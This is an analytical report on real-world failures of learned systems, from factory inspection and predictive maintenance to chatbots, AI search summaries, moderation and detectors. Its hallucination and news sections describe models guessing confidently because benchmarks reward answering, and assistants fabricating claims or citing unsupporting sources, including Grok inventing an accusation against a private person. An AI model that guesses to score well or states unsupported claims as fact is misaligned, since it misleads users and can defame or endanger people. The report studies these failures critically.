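Robots that followed fixed programs killed people in similar ways long before factories used learned models. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes how a transfer vehicle at a Ford plant in Michigan crushed a worker in 1979 after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. In 1981 a maintenance worker in Japan was killed after he jumped over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it.

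More recent records are similar. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a fatal 2018 accident in which a 63-year-old adjusted a sensor inside a robot's enclosure and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The employee watched two full cycles, then stepped closer during the third, and the arm came down and struck them. In April 2025 a robot arm crushed a mechanic at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, citing the Detroit News, describes a lawsuit alleging that someone had bypassed a safety mechanism with a special key, which no court has established.

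In one Japanese case that did involve a sensor, a worker at a car-parts factory lost his right hand in a press in March 2025. The Handa Labour Standards Inspection Office referred the company to prosecutors on suspicion of running the press with a broken light-beam safety device (*労働安全衛生法違反の疑いで書類送検*, 2025). Such a device stops the press when something interrupts the beam, and does not learn from examples.

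None of these records lists a learned model as the cause, and public accident records rarely do. These few cases are not a systematic sample, and the omission is weak evidence that no learned model was involved, because an entry typically describes where the worker stood and what the machine did. In The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*, for example, the robot "cycled while the employee was within the danger zone" in 2017. That could equally describe a machine with no means of detecting people or one whose learned detector missed someone. Investigators would have to record what kind of sensing a machine had before anyone could count such misses.

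### Inspection models that learn only from good parts

A new production line soon produces thousands of good parts but few defective ones, and nobody can list in advance every way a part might be defective. Engineers therefore often train inspection models only on pictures of good parts. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) adds that such pictures are easier to collect and need no laborious labelling.

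Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, describe one such system. It starts with a large vision model that other researchers trained on general images. This model converts each small square of a picture, 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The system stores a varied selection of these lists from good parts. When a new part arrives, it compares every square with the stored ones:

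anomaly score of a square = distance to the most similar stored square from a good part

SuperADD makes this comparison at four layers of the vision model and averages the results. The system needs no pictures of defects at any stage. To set the alarm threshold, it scores good parts that it had held back, finds the value that 95% of their scores stay below, and multiplies it by a fixed factor, typically 1.3 to 1.5.

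The score measures how unfamiliar a square looks, which is only a proxy for whether the part is defective. If a lamp ages or sunlight reaches the line, good parts look different from the stored examples and the system may reject them. The same could happen when a new supplier's steel has a slightly different finish, or when the plant starts making a variant with a printed pattern. Engineers can add the new appearance to the stored examples or raise the threshold, but the system may then also accept a faint scratch.

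Some defective products contain only things that look normal on their own, such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry-juice label. Heckler-Kram and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem from visible damage. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD often fails to detect missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. This is probably because the image squares where the part should be look like ordinary background.

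### What happens when the lighting changes

For several years researchers compared inspection methods on MVTec AD, a set of pictures from the German software company MVTec. The best methods' scores eventually differed by less than a percentage point, so the company released a harder set in 2025. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 pictures in eight inspection scenarios, with transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects.

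The training pictures show only good parts in regular lighting. MVTec provides two hidden test sets. One uses regular lighting, and the other uses lighting chosen at random from four to six conditions for each kind of object. *SuperAD* (2025), a report on an earlier version of SuperADD, lists underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources among these conditions. Both sets show the same scenes, so the difference between the scores on them measures the effect of lighting alone.

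The score compares the pixels that a method marks as defective with those that really are:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, and the detection rate is the share of defective pixels that the method marks.

| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
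| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL, winner of a 2025 challenge | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

EfficientAD and MSFlow, which predate the challenge, lost about half their score when the lighting changed. PatchCore's score was already so low that it could barely fall. The newer methods lost very little, and Heckler-Kram and colleagues attribute their robustness to the entrants' use of artificially altered training pictures. SuperADD, for example, randomly scales the brightness of its training pictures up or down by as much as 20%. So engineers can largely prepare a model for a change in lighting if they expect it, as the entrants did because the challenge was about lighting. But a factory's engineers do not know in advance how the next supplier's parts will look, and the benchmark does not test for that kind of change.

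The results also differed widely between objects, which the averages do not show. SuperADD's F1 score fell only from 88.5% to 86.1% on fabric, but from 26.4% to 18.4% on wall plugs and from 11.6% to 0.4% on cans. A low F1 does not always mean that a defect was missed, because a method that finds a scratch but outlines it badly also scores low. Still, 0.4% on cans means that SuperADD marked almost none of the defective area correctly.

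In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained the same method on the older benchmark and the new one to compare its performance. Its AUROC fell from 99.7% to 63.4%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective picture gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. A separate score for locating the defects fell from 95.0% to 54.9%.

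Lighting seems to explain only a small part of this. On the hidden test sets, a stricter version of the location score fell from 34.5% in regular lighting to 28.5% in mixed lighting, so the method already did badly in the lighting it was trained on. Harder objects and subtler defects probably explain most of the rest. Roming and colleagues report that some defects on cans in the public test pictures are barely visible to the human eye. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that a setting that worked well on the older benchmark was not the best on the new pictures, so a supplier's default settings may not suit a plant's own parts.

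Product variety can be as damaging as difficult lighting. *Kaputt* (2025) presents a data set of many kinds of items in varying poses, some with printed holes or natural creases that resemble damage. None of the anomaly-detection methods and general vision-language models it tested exceeded an AUROC of 56.96%. Models trained on many labelled defects did much better, but a new production line rarely has that many. *ISP-AD*, which collected its real defects on a factory floor, argues that most public data sets favour ideal imaging conditions and so overstate how well the methods would work in production.

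### Why most alarms can be false

Even when a model handles the lighting well, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a camera inspects 100,000 parts, 100 of them defective. If it detects 95% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it will flag 95 defective parts and 999 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
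| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Five defective parts escape. The camera flags 1,094 parts, but only 95 of them, or 8.7%, are defective. Good parts are so much more common that 1% of them is about ten times the number of all the defective ones. In general,

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of parts that are defective, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. If an ageing lamp doubled it to 2%, only 4.5% of the alarms would be real.

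The usual summary figures do not show this problem. The camera judges 98,996 parts correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%, but passing every part without inspection would give 99.9%. AUROC does not show it either, because it does not depend on how common defects are.

The operator who rechecks the flagged parts finds more than ten good ones for every defective one. After a few hundred, the operator reasonably expects the next part to be good, and is right 91% of the time. When the line is running late, the operator is tempted to give each part only a quick glance or to release a whole tray, but the defective parts are in those same trays. If the operator releases 30% of the defective parts that the camera flagged, 28 or 29 escape in addition to the five that the camera missed. The camera and operator together then catch 66.5% of the defects, although a test of the camera alone would still show 95%.

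A plant can reduce alarms by raising the threshold, but more defects will then get through. A slower second check that uses a different kind of measurement may be better, since it only has to examine about 1% of the parts.

### Predicting breakdowns

Failure-prediction models usually use readings such as vibration or temperature to warn the maintenance team that a part is failing. Training them requires recordings of failures, which are scarce because well-run plants try to replace worn parts before they break. The recordings therefore stop before the stage that is most important for training. When a part does break, staff might not take it apart to find out which component failed first, and the recording then has no reliable label.

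Much of the research concerns bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction. Since real failures are rare, researchers record damaged bearings on test rigs. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, point out that typical data sets contain far more faulty recordings than healthy ones. In a plant, the proportions are reversed. One widely used set, from Case Western Reserve University, has only one healthy configuration. Public data also include few examples of bearings with two faults at once.

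Published results for models that detect bearing faults may overstate how well the models work on new bearings. Vieira and colleagues reviewed 18 papers from 2025, and 17 of them reported results above 97%. None of the 18 described a test on bearings that were absent from the training data, so the models could have recognised individual bearings instead of their faults. In earlier studies that used stricter tests, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60%.

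Part of that fall could have come from training on fewer bearings, since some were held back for the test. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings, and performance still dropped on the unfamiliar ones. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive, which suggests that a plant would gain more by recording many machines briefly than by recording one at length. However, a few studies of a data set from Paderborn University reported strong results, including an accuracy of 98.3%, even though they apparently kept the training and test bearings strictly separate. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

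False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose a plant checks 500 motors once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The maintenance team would get about five false warnings a day, or some 1,800 a year, against perhaps ten real failures a year. Vieira and colleagues consider a miss much more costly than a false alarm in industrial maintenance, so there is reason to accept some false warnings. But if there are so many that the team learns to ignore warnings, it will miss real failures anyway.

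The fall to 40–60% accuracy occurred in tests within a single data set. A plant that buys a ready-made system needs it to work on another machine, with a different mounting, load and background vibration. Few studies have trained a model on one test rig and tested it on another, and Vieira and colleagues call this a complex challenge. Their own experiments train and test each model on the same rig, so they don't measure accuracy on an unfamiliar machine or in a working factory. Accuracy there is unlikely to be higher. A plant can test the system on its own machines, but if it has only a few failures a year, it may need several years to measure the detection rate with any precision.

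## What has gone wrong in online content

An online service can't test its models in a fixed setting, as a factory can on its own machines, because millions of people send it questions and posts on subjects that nobody listed in advance. Some of these models generate or summarise content, such as chatbots and search summaries. Others judge content, for example by removing posts, closing accounts or flagging a video as fake. People can lose their livelihood because of a false judgement, and a missed threat can put them in danger.

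### Why language models state falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it answers questions well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining creates plausible false statements, or hallucinations, and that the usual way of grading models makes them persist afterwards.

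When the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can learn it only by reading it. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but another person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. By the Good-Turing estimate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often the next question will concern a fact missing from that text. A model that answers such a question has to guess, and a guessed birthday is nearly always wrong.

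Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that answer a question no other statement answers, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The bound is then

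0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

so a well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of these questions wrong. With one million statements the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. The simpler version, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is a good approximation only for very large collections.

The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but not of much medical knowledge.

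Calibration is the assumption that matters most for products. In this proof it means that the model's output and the training text fall about equally often among the responses the model rates as fairly probable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because the training text usually gives an answer. Pretraining pushes the difference between the two rates, δ, towards zero, since otherwise the model could lower its average penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down. Post-training can undo this. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A product could avoid them by answering from a fixed database and otherwise responding "I don't know".

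An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions or the option of not answering. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements, one form of the earlier bound gives no useful information once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of those statements. It derives complementary bounds.

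Kalai and colleagues' second claim is that grading rewards guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This scoring is a badly chosen objective, and better training data would not correct it.

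Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model with 60% confidence would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answered, so it should abstain, while one with 95% confidence would have an expected score of half a point. They support the proposal by reasoning about incentives rather than by experiment, so how much it would reduce errors in practice is an open question.

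### Assistants answering questions about the news

Commercial assistants usually search the web before they answer, which gives them facts that their training text lacked, but they are still not reliable on the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages overall, and asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers.

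The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Results also varied by subject. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A death toll changes daily, so an answer can be wrong because it repeats a figure published the day before.

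The raters judged which problems were "significant", and they worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act. Many of the problems, such as a missing link, would harm nobody. The 20% figure for accuracy is therefore a better guide to the risk for readers than the 45% figure.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3% to 0.5%. This could be because developers reward answering over admitting doubt, but other changes to the products could explain it equally well.

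A Polish research body, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, presented a repeat of the study in January 2026. Its results were close to those from other countries, according to Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. The EBU (2025) said that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, which are the best measurement of the assistants' errors but describe products from mid-2025. By then, 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

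A smaller test found the kind of error that can ruin a private person's reputation. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Québec's main news every day for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote that a missing toddler's mother had abandoned her daughter by a highway to go on holiday. No news outlet had reported this. The chatbots gave Roy 839 web addresses as sources, but only 311 led to an actual article. Fewer than half of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary.

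### Apple's false news alerts

Apple's summaries of news notifications contained errors even though they involved no search. In late 2024 Apple began using a language model to condense several iPhone notifications into one line, displayed under the publisher's name. In December the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. A summary of New York Times alerts said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

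Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It later brought them back as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. The company published no analysis of the cause. The model's input was the original alerts, which were correct, so the errors did not come from missing facts. Headlines leave out context, and a model that compresses several of them further can easily drop a word that is essential to the meaning, such as "warrant".

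### Health answers in search summaries

Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, above its ordinary search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some gave dangerous medical advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes this as the opposite of what doctors often recommend. Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity.

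The liver example could delay treatment, because people with serious liver disease can have normal test results. A spokeswoman for the British Liver Trust warned of this false reassurance in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports that Google disputed the Guardian's findings, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. Google's clinicians concluded that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and that high-quality websites supported it. Both sides may be right about the liver tests, since a list of ranges can be correct and still mislead someone who doesn't know that a normal result doesn't rule out serious disease.

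Google removed the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question, but summaries still appeared for "lft reference range", which asks the same thing using the abbreviation for liver function test. Blocking the summary for one wording protects only the people who use that wording, because the underlying fault remains.

Newspaper examples can't show how common such errors are. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and AI overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. The overviews were marked against these criteria by GPT-4.1, another language model, which in an earlier check had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another.

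For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases, or about 460 times. One criterion, for example, warned against advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% rate does not apply to health answers in general, because it covers only questions where a physician could foresee a particular mistake. Omissions were much more common than false claims and accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. The overviews did better in emergencies, urging suitably prompt care in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21.

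HealthBench questions are longer and harder than most searches. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions of 44 words or fewer, and their main conclusions held.

Nobody knows how many people such answers have harmed. Menczer (2026) explains in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. A patient who skips a follow-up appointment may never connect the decision with a search, whereas a car crash leaves wreckage and a police report. The number of people exposed is certainly large. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also describes chatbots recommending that infants drink water.

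Pressure on the companies is growing. A German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026). In November 2026, Liver UK and other health charities asked the British government to set safety standards for AI health information and monitor its effect on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

### Which errors come from training and which from retrieved pages

An answer based on a web search can go wrong in several places, and each needs a different repair.

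| Error | Example | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Answer repeats an unsuitable page | Gemini used a satirical Radio France programme as evidence that Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute | Retrieval, and failure to recognise satire |
| Answer makes a claim found on no cited page | An overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head | Training, or a source the answer does not cite |
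| Answer contradicts a page it cites | 2.66% of claims in one large audit of overviews | Misreading of the page, or training that overrides it |
| Answer omits a necessary condition | Liver test ranges without age or sex | Summarising, or a page with the same omission |

For their audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each claim against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about the rest of the unsupported claims.

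Some of this comes from how it was measured. Xu and colleagues did not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures had also changed by the time the crawler read the page.

Health was the best category in this audit, with 94.8% of claims consistent with their sources. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check were supported, plus or minus about 12 points. Differences in method explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, from popular searches, and compared each claim with every page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues asked thousands of difficult questions and used a stricter checker, whose results they then corrected.

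Neither figure measures whether claims are true, since an unsupported claim can be correct and a supported one can repeat an error from the cited page. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how well it met the physicians' criteria. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

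This suggests that the answers came more from Gemini's training than from the cited pages, and that the citations were perhaps added afterwards. But the pages themselves may have been out of date, which would also weaken the relationship, and Gemini may have learned from the same pages during training. Separating these explanations would require asking Gemini the same questions with and without retrieval. Until that is done, people outside Google can seldom trace a harmful health answer in an overview to one cause. For readers, a citation beside a medical claim is poor evidence that the claim is right.

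### Moderation in languages with little training data

A moderation model scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The service automatically removes posts with high scores and may send doubtful ones to human reviewers. To train such a model, a company needs many labelled posts in each language, and people who know the language well enough to label them.

In 2022 the consultancy BSR published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, a review Meta had requested of its decisions during the fighting between Israel and Hamas. BSR found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had a model for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which partly explains why it missed Hebrew incitement.

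The wrongful removals are closer to the robot-arm camera's failures. BSR thought Meta's Arabic models were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. The dialect is less common than others, and reviewers who often didn't know it well labelled the examples, so the models probably learned the reviewers' mistakes. This would combine missing cases with consistently wrong labels, although BSR inferred it and did not measure it. Human error also contributed when a contractor's employee put the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa mosque on a block list, apparently by confusing it with the name of an armed group.

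Meta then built a Hebrew model, but The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta had not been applying it to Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data. According to the same report, Meta also lowered, from 80% to 25%, how certain its software had to be before hiding comments from the Palestinian territories. At the lower threshold, the software also hides more harmless comments, especially where the model is least accurate.

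Campaigners have tested whether platforms miss incitement by submitting advertisements that call for violence and withdrawing them before publication. In 2022 Global Witness submitted 12 in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used official language, and Facebook approved them all. In a similar test in Kenya, Facebook approved advertisements in both Swahili and English, after initially rejecting the English ones over grammar and profanity. English is the language with the most training data, so a lack of data in languages such as Amharic cannot be the only fault in the approval process.

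The shortage of data persists. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, who said that companies restrict access to the posts researchers need and that methods designed for English cope badly with the structure of these languages. Interviews can't establish error rates, and companies rarely publish them by language. When Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. That is an overall figure, and the rate in Quechua could be much higher.

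### Accounts closed over suspected child abuse material

Companies find most known images of child abuse by comparing each upload's digital fingerprint with those of confirmed images. This involves no learned judgement about what the picture shows. To find new images, they use classifiers trained on examples, and these classifiers can mistake an innocent photograph for abuse.

The New York Times described such a case in 2022. A father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs.

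More training data might not have helped. A medical photograph and an abusive one can look alike and differ only in why someone took them, which the pixels may not show. A human reviewer at Google also saw the photographs and did not correct the error. More seriously, neither the father's explanation nor the police's finding changed the decision.

In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored three accounts after the BBC raised the cases, and more than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them. Some had lost businesses that depended on their accounts. People who contact a journalist are not a representative sample, so the error rate cannot be estimated from these reports. Meta did not explain what had gone wrong, so it is also unclear whether a classifier was at fault. Even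 a very low error rate would produce many false accusations, because almost all uploads are innocent.

### Detectors of deepfakes and AI-written text

A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that imitates a real person. Researchers usually train and test deepfake detectors on collections made with a few known generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks.

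Detectors improved when the team trained them further on the new material, which is good evidence that missing cases caused part of the fall. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but fell short of human forensic analysts. The figures describe the detectors and forgeries of 2024. Both have changed since, and every new generator can produce fakes unlike those a detector was trained on, so a detector's score should be reported with its date.

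For text, false alarms are the greater danger because a teacher may use one to accuse a student of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren.

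The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was. AI-written text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.6%. The AI's edits made the essays look more human to the detectors, which is strong evidence that they were using predictable wording as a shortcut.

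Some newer AI-writing detectors raise far fewer false alarms. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that the best commercial product they tested, Pangram, had a false-alarm rate close to zero on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. A university therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate of the product it uses, measured on writing like that of its own students.

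## Deciding what data are needed and checking them

Developers can find many missing cases and wrong labels before a system goes into use, but first they have to write down what the data should contain. The work has eight steps, shown here for a driverless car that must detect pedestrians:

1. State the operating domain, such as city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, at any hour and in five types of weather.
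2. List the hazards, such as missing a child who steps out from behind a parked van.
3. Derive data requirements from the hazards, such as a minimum number of images of partly hidden children at night.
4. Collect the images.
5. Label them, following written instructions.
6. Audit the labels and count the images that meet each requirement.
7. Split the data into a training set and a test set that have no people or scenes in common.
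8. Record which version of the data, labels and split each model used.

An audit usually reveals gaps, so most teams go through some of these steps more than once.

### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, an International Organization for Standardization specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, arranges similar steps into a life cycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Implementation covers collecting and labelling the data. Verification checks the data against the written requirements, while validation checks whether they are good enough for the intended use. A data set can pass verification and still fail validation if the requirements omit something important.

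To find such omissions, a team can carry out a hazard and operability study, applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. For pedestrians at night, these words prompt the team to consider whether the data set has none, has too few, or labels them as something else. A team can also use fault tree analysis, which starts from a known hazard, such as hitting a child, and works backwards to possible causes in the data. The guide words are better for finding gaps nobody has noticed, but the result depends heavily on the experts taking part.

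Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of software that assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road or pedestrian. One requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. In their examples, a set of 11,000 fully labelled images passes and one of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled also fails, which would alert the team that 1,500 images had not gone through labelling.

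Another requirement is that labelled pedestrians be no more than 70% hidden, so one who is 70.1% hidden fails. A recorded value of 70.0% also fails if someone measured it wrongly. The engineers then use their experience to guess at errors the requirements do not cover, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. They create simulated scenes with dangerous shadows and add them to the test set.

The case illustrates the bookkeeping well, but it involves no trained model, so it is not evidence that data meeting these requirements would make a car safer. The requirements are also weak. Ten thousand daytime images would satisfy the first. The second sets a maximum but no minimum, so a data set in which every pedestrian is in full view would satisfy it, even though the child behind the van is the one in danger. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically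 adequate, but don't show the calculation.

They also reviewed the documentation of four public datasets of real driving, including KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, against nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800. All four had explicit evidence that their data were traceable and free from corruption. None had full evidence that its labels were accurate, that it covered the necessary conditions or that its training and test data were independent. A company that uses public data therefore has to check these properties itself.

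### Covering combinations of conditions

A requirement derived from a hazard usually concerns a combination of conditions, such as a child who is partly hidden at night. Situation coverage measures how many such combinations a data set or test programme includes:

situation coverage = situations included / situations possible

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to cameras that are dirty, damaged or badly fitted. They take an existing list of 30 causes of poor camera performance and leave out those that only slow or interrupt the stream of images. Their table contains 22 causes in five groups. Each cause has two or three states, such as no scratch on the lens, a tolerable scratch or one that impairs detection. They then list every combination of states within each group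 and delete the infeasible ones.

| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

The six causes in the "use" group, for example, have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations, of which 108 remain. Each situation becomes part of a safety requirement, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres despite a given camera fault.

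*Robustness Requirement Coverage* is a position paper without an experiment, so these counts are its only results, and its expert judgements are illustrative. The grids do not combine conditions from different groups. For example, a scratched lens belongs to "use" and a sensor overwhelmed by bright light to "environment", so none of the 252 situations includes both, although low sun on a scratched lens is an obvious danger. Including every combination across the groups would produce 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million, situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work.

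A smaller grid is easier to use. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) classify a warehouse vehicle's situation with four yes-or-no questions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby. This gives 2⁴ = 16 situations. They then assign probabilities to moving from each situation to another or to a failure. In their example, the probability of failure at each step is 1% when nothing is nearby and 7% when a person is present, so a team could collect more data with people present. However, they drop any situation that did not occur during testing, which could remove the rare and dangerous cases that a grid is meant to reveal.

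Suppose the team working on the pedestrian detector distinguishes four light levels, five types of weather, three age groups and three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). That gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. A minimum of 300 images per combination would require 180 × 300 = 54,000 images, many of them for combinations that rarely occur.

Pairwise coverage reduces this number. It requires every pair of conditions, such as "fog" and "child", to appear together somewhere, but not every combination of all four. Light and weather alone have 20 pairs, so at least 20 cells are necessary, and these 20 are enough:

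| | Daylight | Dusk | Lit street at night | Unlit street at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Child, in full view | Adult, partly hidden | Older adult, mostly hidden | Child, in full view |
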